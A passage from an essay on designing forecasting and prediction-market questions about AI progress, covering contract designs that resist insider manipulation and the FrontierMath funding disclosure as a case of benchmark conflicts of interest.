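### Questions that a company can't decide alone

*Different Markets* proposes removing the most tempting contracts from betting markets. A contract on whether a company will announce AGI is an obvious candidate. The public would lose the market price but could still get a forecast, because Metaculus or LEAP can ask the same question with much less money at stake. Moving such questions there seems better than dropping them.

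Other questions only need rewriting, and the evidence on manipulation suggests some designs. A launch contract could pay according to the launch date, much as Polymarket switched to average prices for Bitcoin. For example, it could pay a dollar if the model is out by 1 March and one cent less for each day after that. A price of 70 cents would then mean that traders expect the launch around 31 March, on average.

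An employee who has bet against 10,000 of these shares gains $200 from a two-day delay. On the ordinary contract with a deadline of 31 March, the same delay can be worth $10,000. To make $7,000, the employee would have to hold the model back for 70 days, which colleagues would surely notice. Someone who only knows that the launch is set for 11 March can buy 10,000 shares at 70 cents and collect 90 cents on each, a gain of $2,000. This contract therefore still rewards knowledge of the launch date but pays very little for a short delay, although it doesn't stop an executive who can postpone a model by months.

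Asking about several companies at once also makes it harder for one lab to prevent a milestone, but not harder for it to bring one about. Suppose four labs each have an independent 50% chance of reaching some benchmark score by December. If the question covers only one lab, that lab can cut the chance from 50% to zero by holding its model back. If the question covers a score by any of the four, the chance is about 94%, and one lab holding back lowers it only to about 88%. Real labs' chances move together, so the protection would be somewhat weaker.

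The same change makes matters worse for questions about announcements. If a question asks whether any company will announce AGI, any company's chief executive can settle it as "yes". Such a question needs an outside judge or a test.

In its June proposal, quoted by PYMNTS, the CFTC took the preliminary view that contracts on "aggregate outcomes" can be run consistently with the public interest. If that phrase means results that many people's actions combine to produce, the AI question that fits it best is the number of US jobs in white-collar occupations. But governments also want to know whether a particular lab will pause, and that lab makes the decision however the question is worded.

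### When the source of the answer has ties

An outside judge removes the company's control only if the judge is independent of the company, and forecasters can't always tell whether it is. The best-known example of this problem is FrontierMath, the set of unpublished mathematics problems behind one of LEAP's questions.

Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December in a revised version of its paper, the same day OpenAI announced a record score on the test for its o3 model. Epoch hadn't consistently told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding either. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch's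 agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he called the lack of openness a mistake.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath problems, but its connection to the test mattered to forecasters even if it did not train on them. Outside forecasters predicting the top score in early December 2024 were comparing several companies without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could study it. OpenAI staff who knew of the arrangement had an advantage unrelated to how good their next model was.

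A held-out set is a sensible check, but it has to be large. Suppose a model solves 40% of 250 problems that its developer could see and 30% of 50 that were hidden from the developer. This 10-point gap could easily be chance. With these sample sizes, the check would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap were about 20 percentage points or more.

None of the bans on forecasters would have dealt with a company paying for the test that settles a forecast. If Epoch settles a Kalshi contract, the ban on source-agency staff covers Epoch's employees, but employees of the company that paid for the test are barred only if they have inside information or influence. Under the CFTC's new reporting rule, exchanges will have to name the exact data source behind each settlement by noon on the next business day. They would have to name Epoch but not its funders, and only after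 the betting is over. LEAP's institute can adjust or throw out a result if leaked problems raised a score, but somebody has to tell it about the leak.

The remedy that follows from the case is to ask the organization behind a test, before forecasting opens, which companies have paid for it, which have seen the problems or answers, and whether any agreement prevents a full reply. Markets, platforms and panels could all do this and publish the answers next to the forecasting question. In November 2024 Epoch couldn't have named OpenAI, but it could perhaps have replied that it wasn't free to say who its funders were. That answer would have given a question writer good reason to choose a different benchmark.
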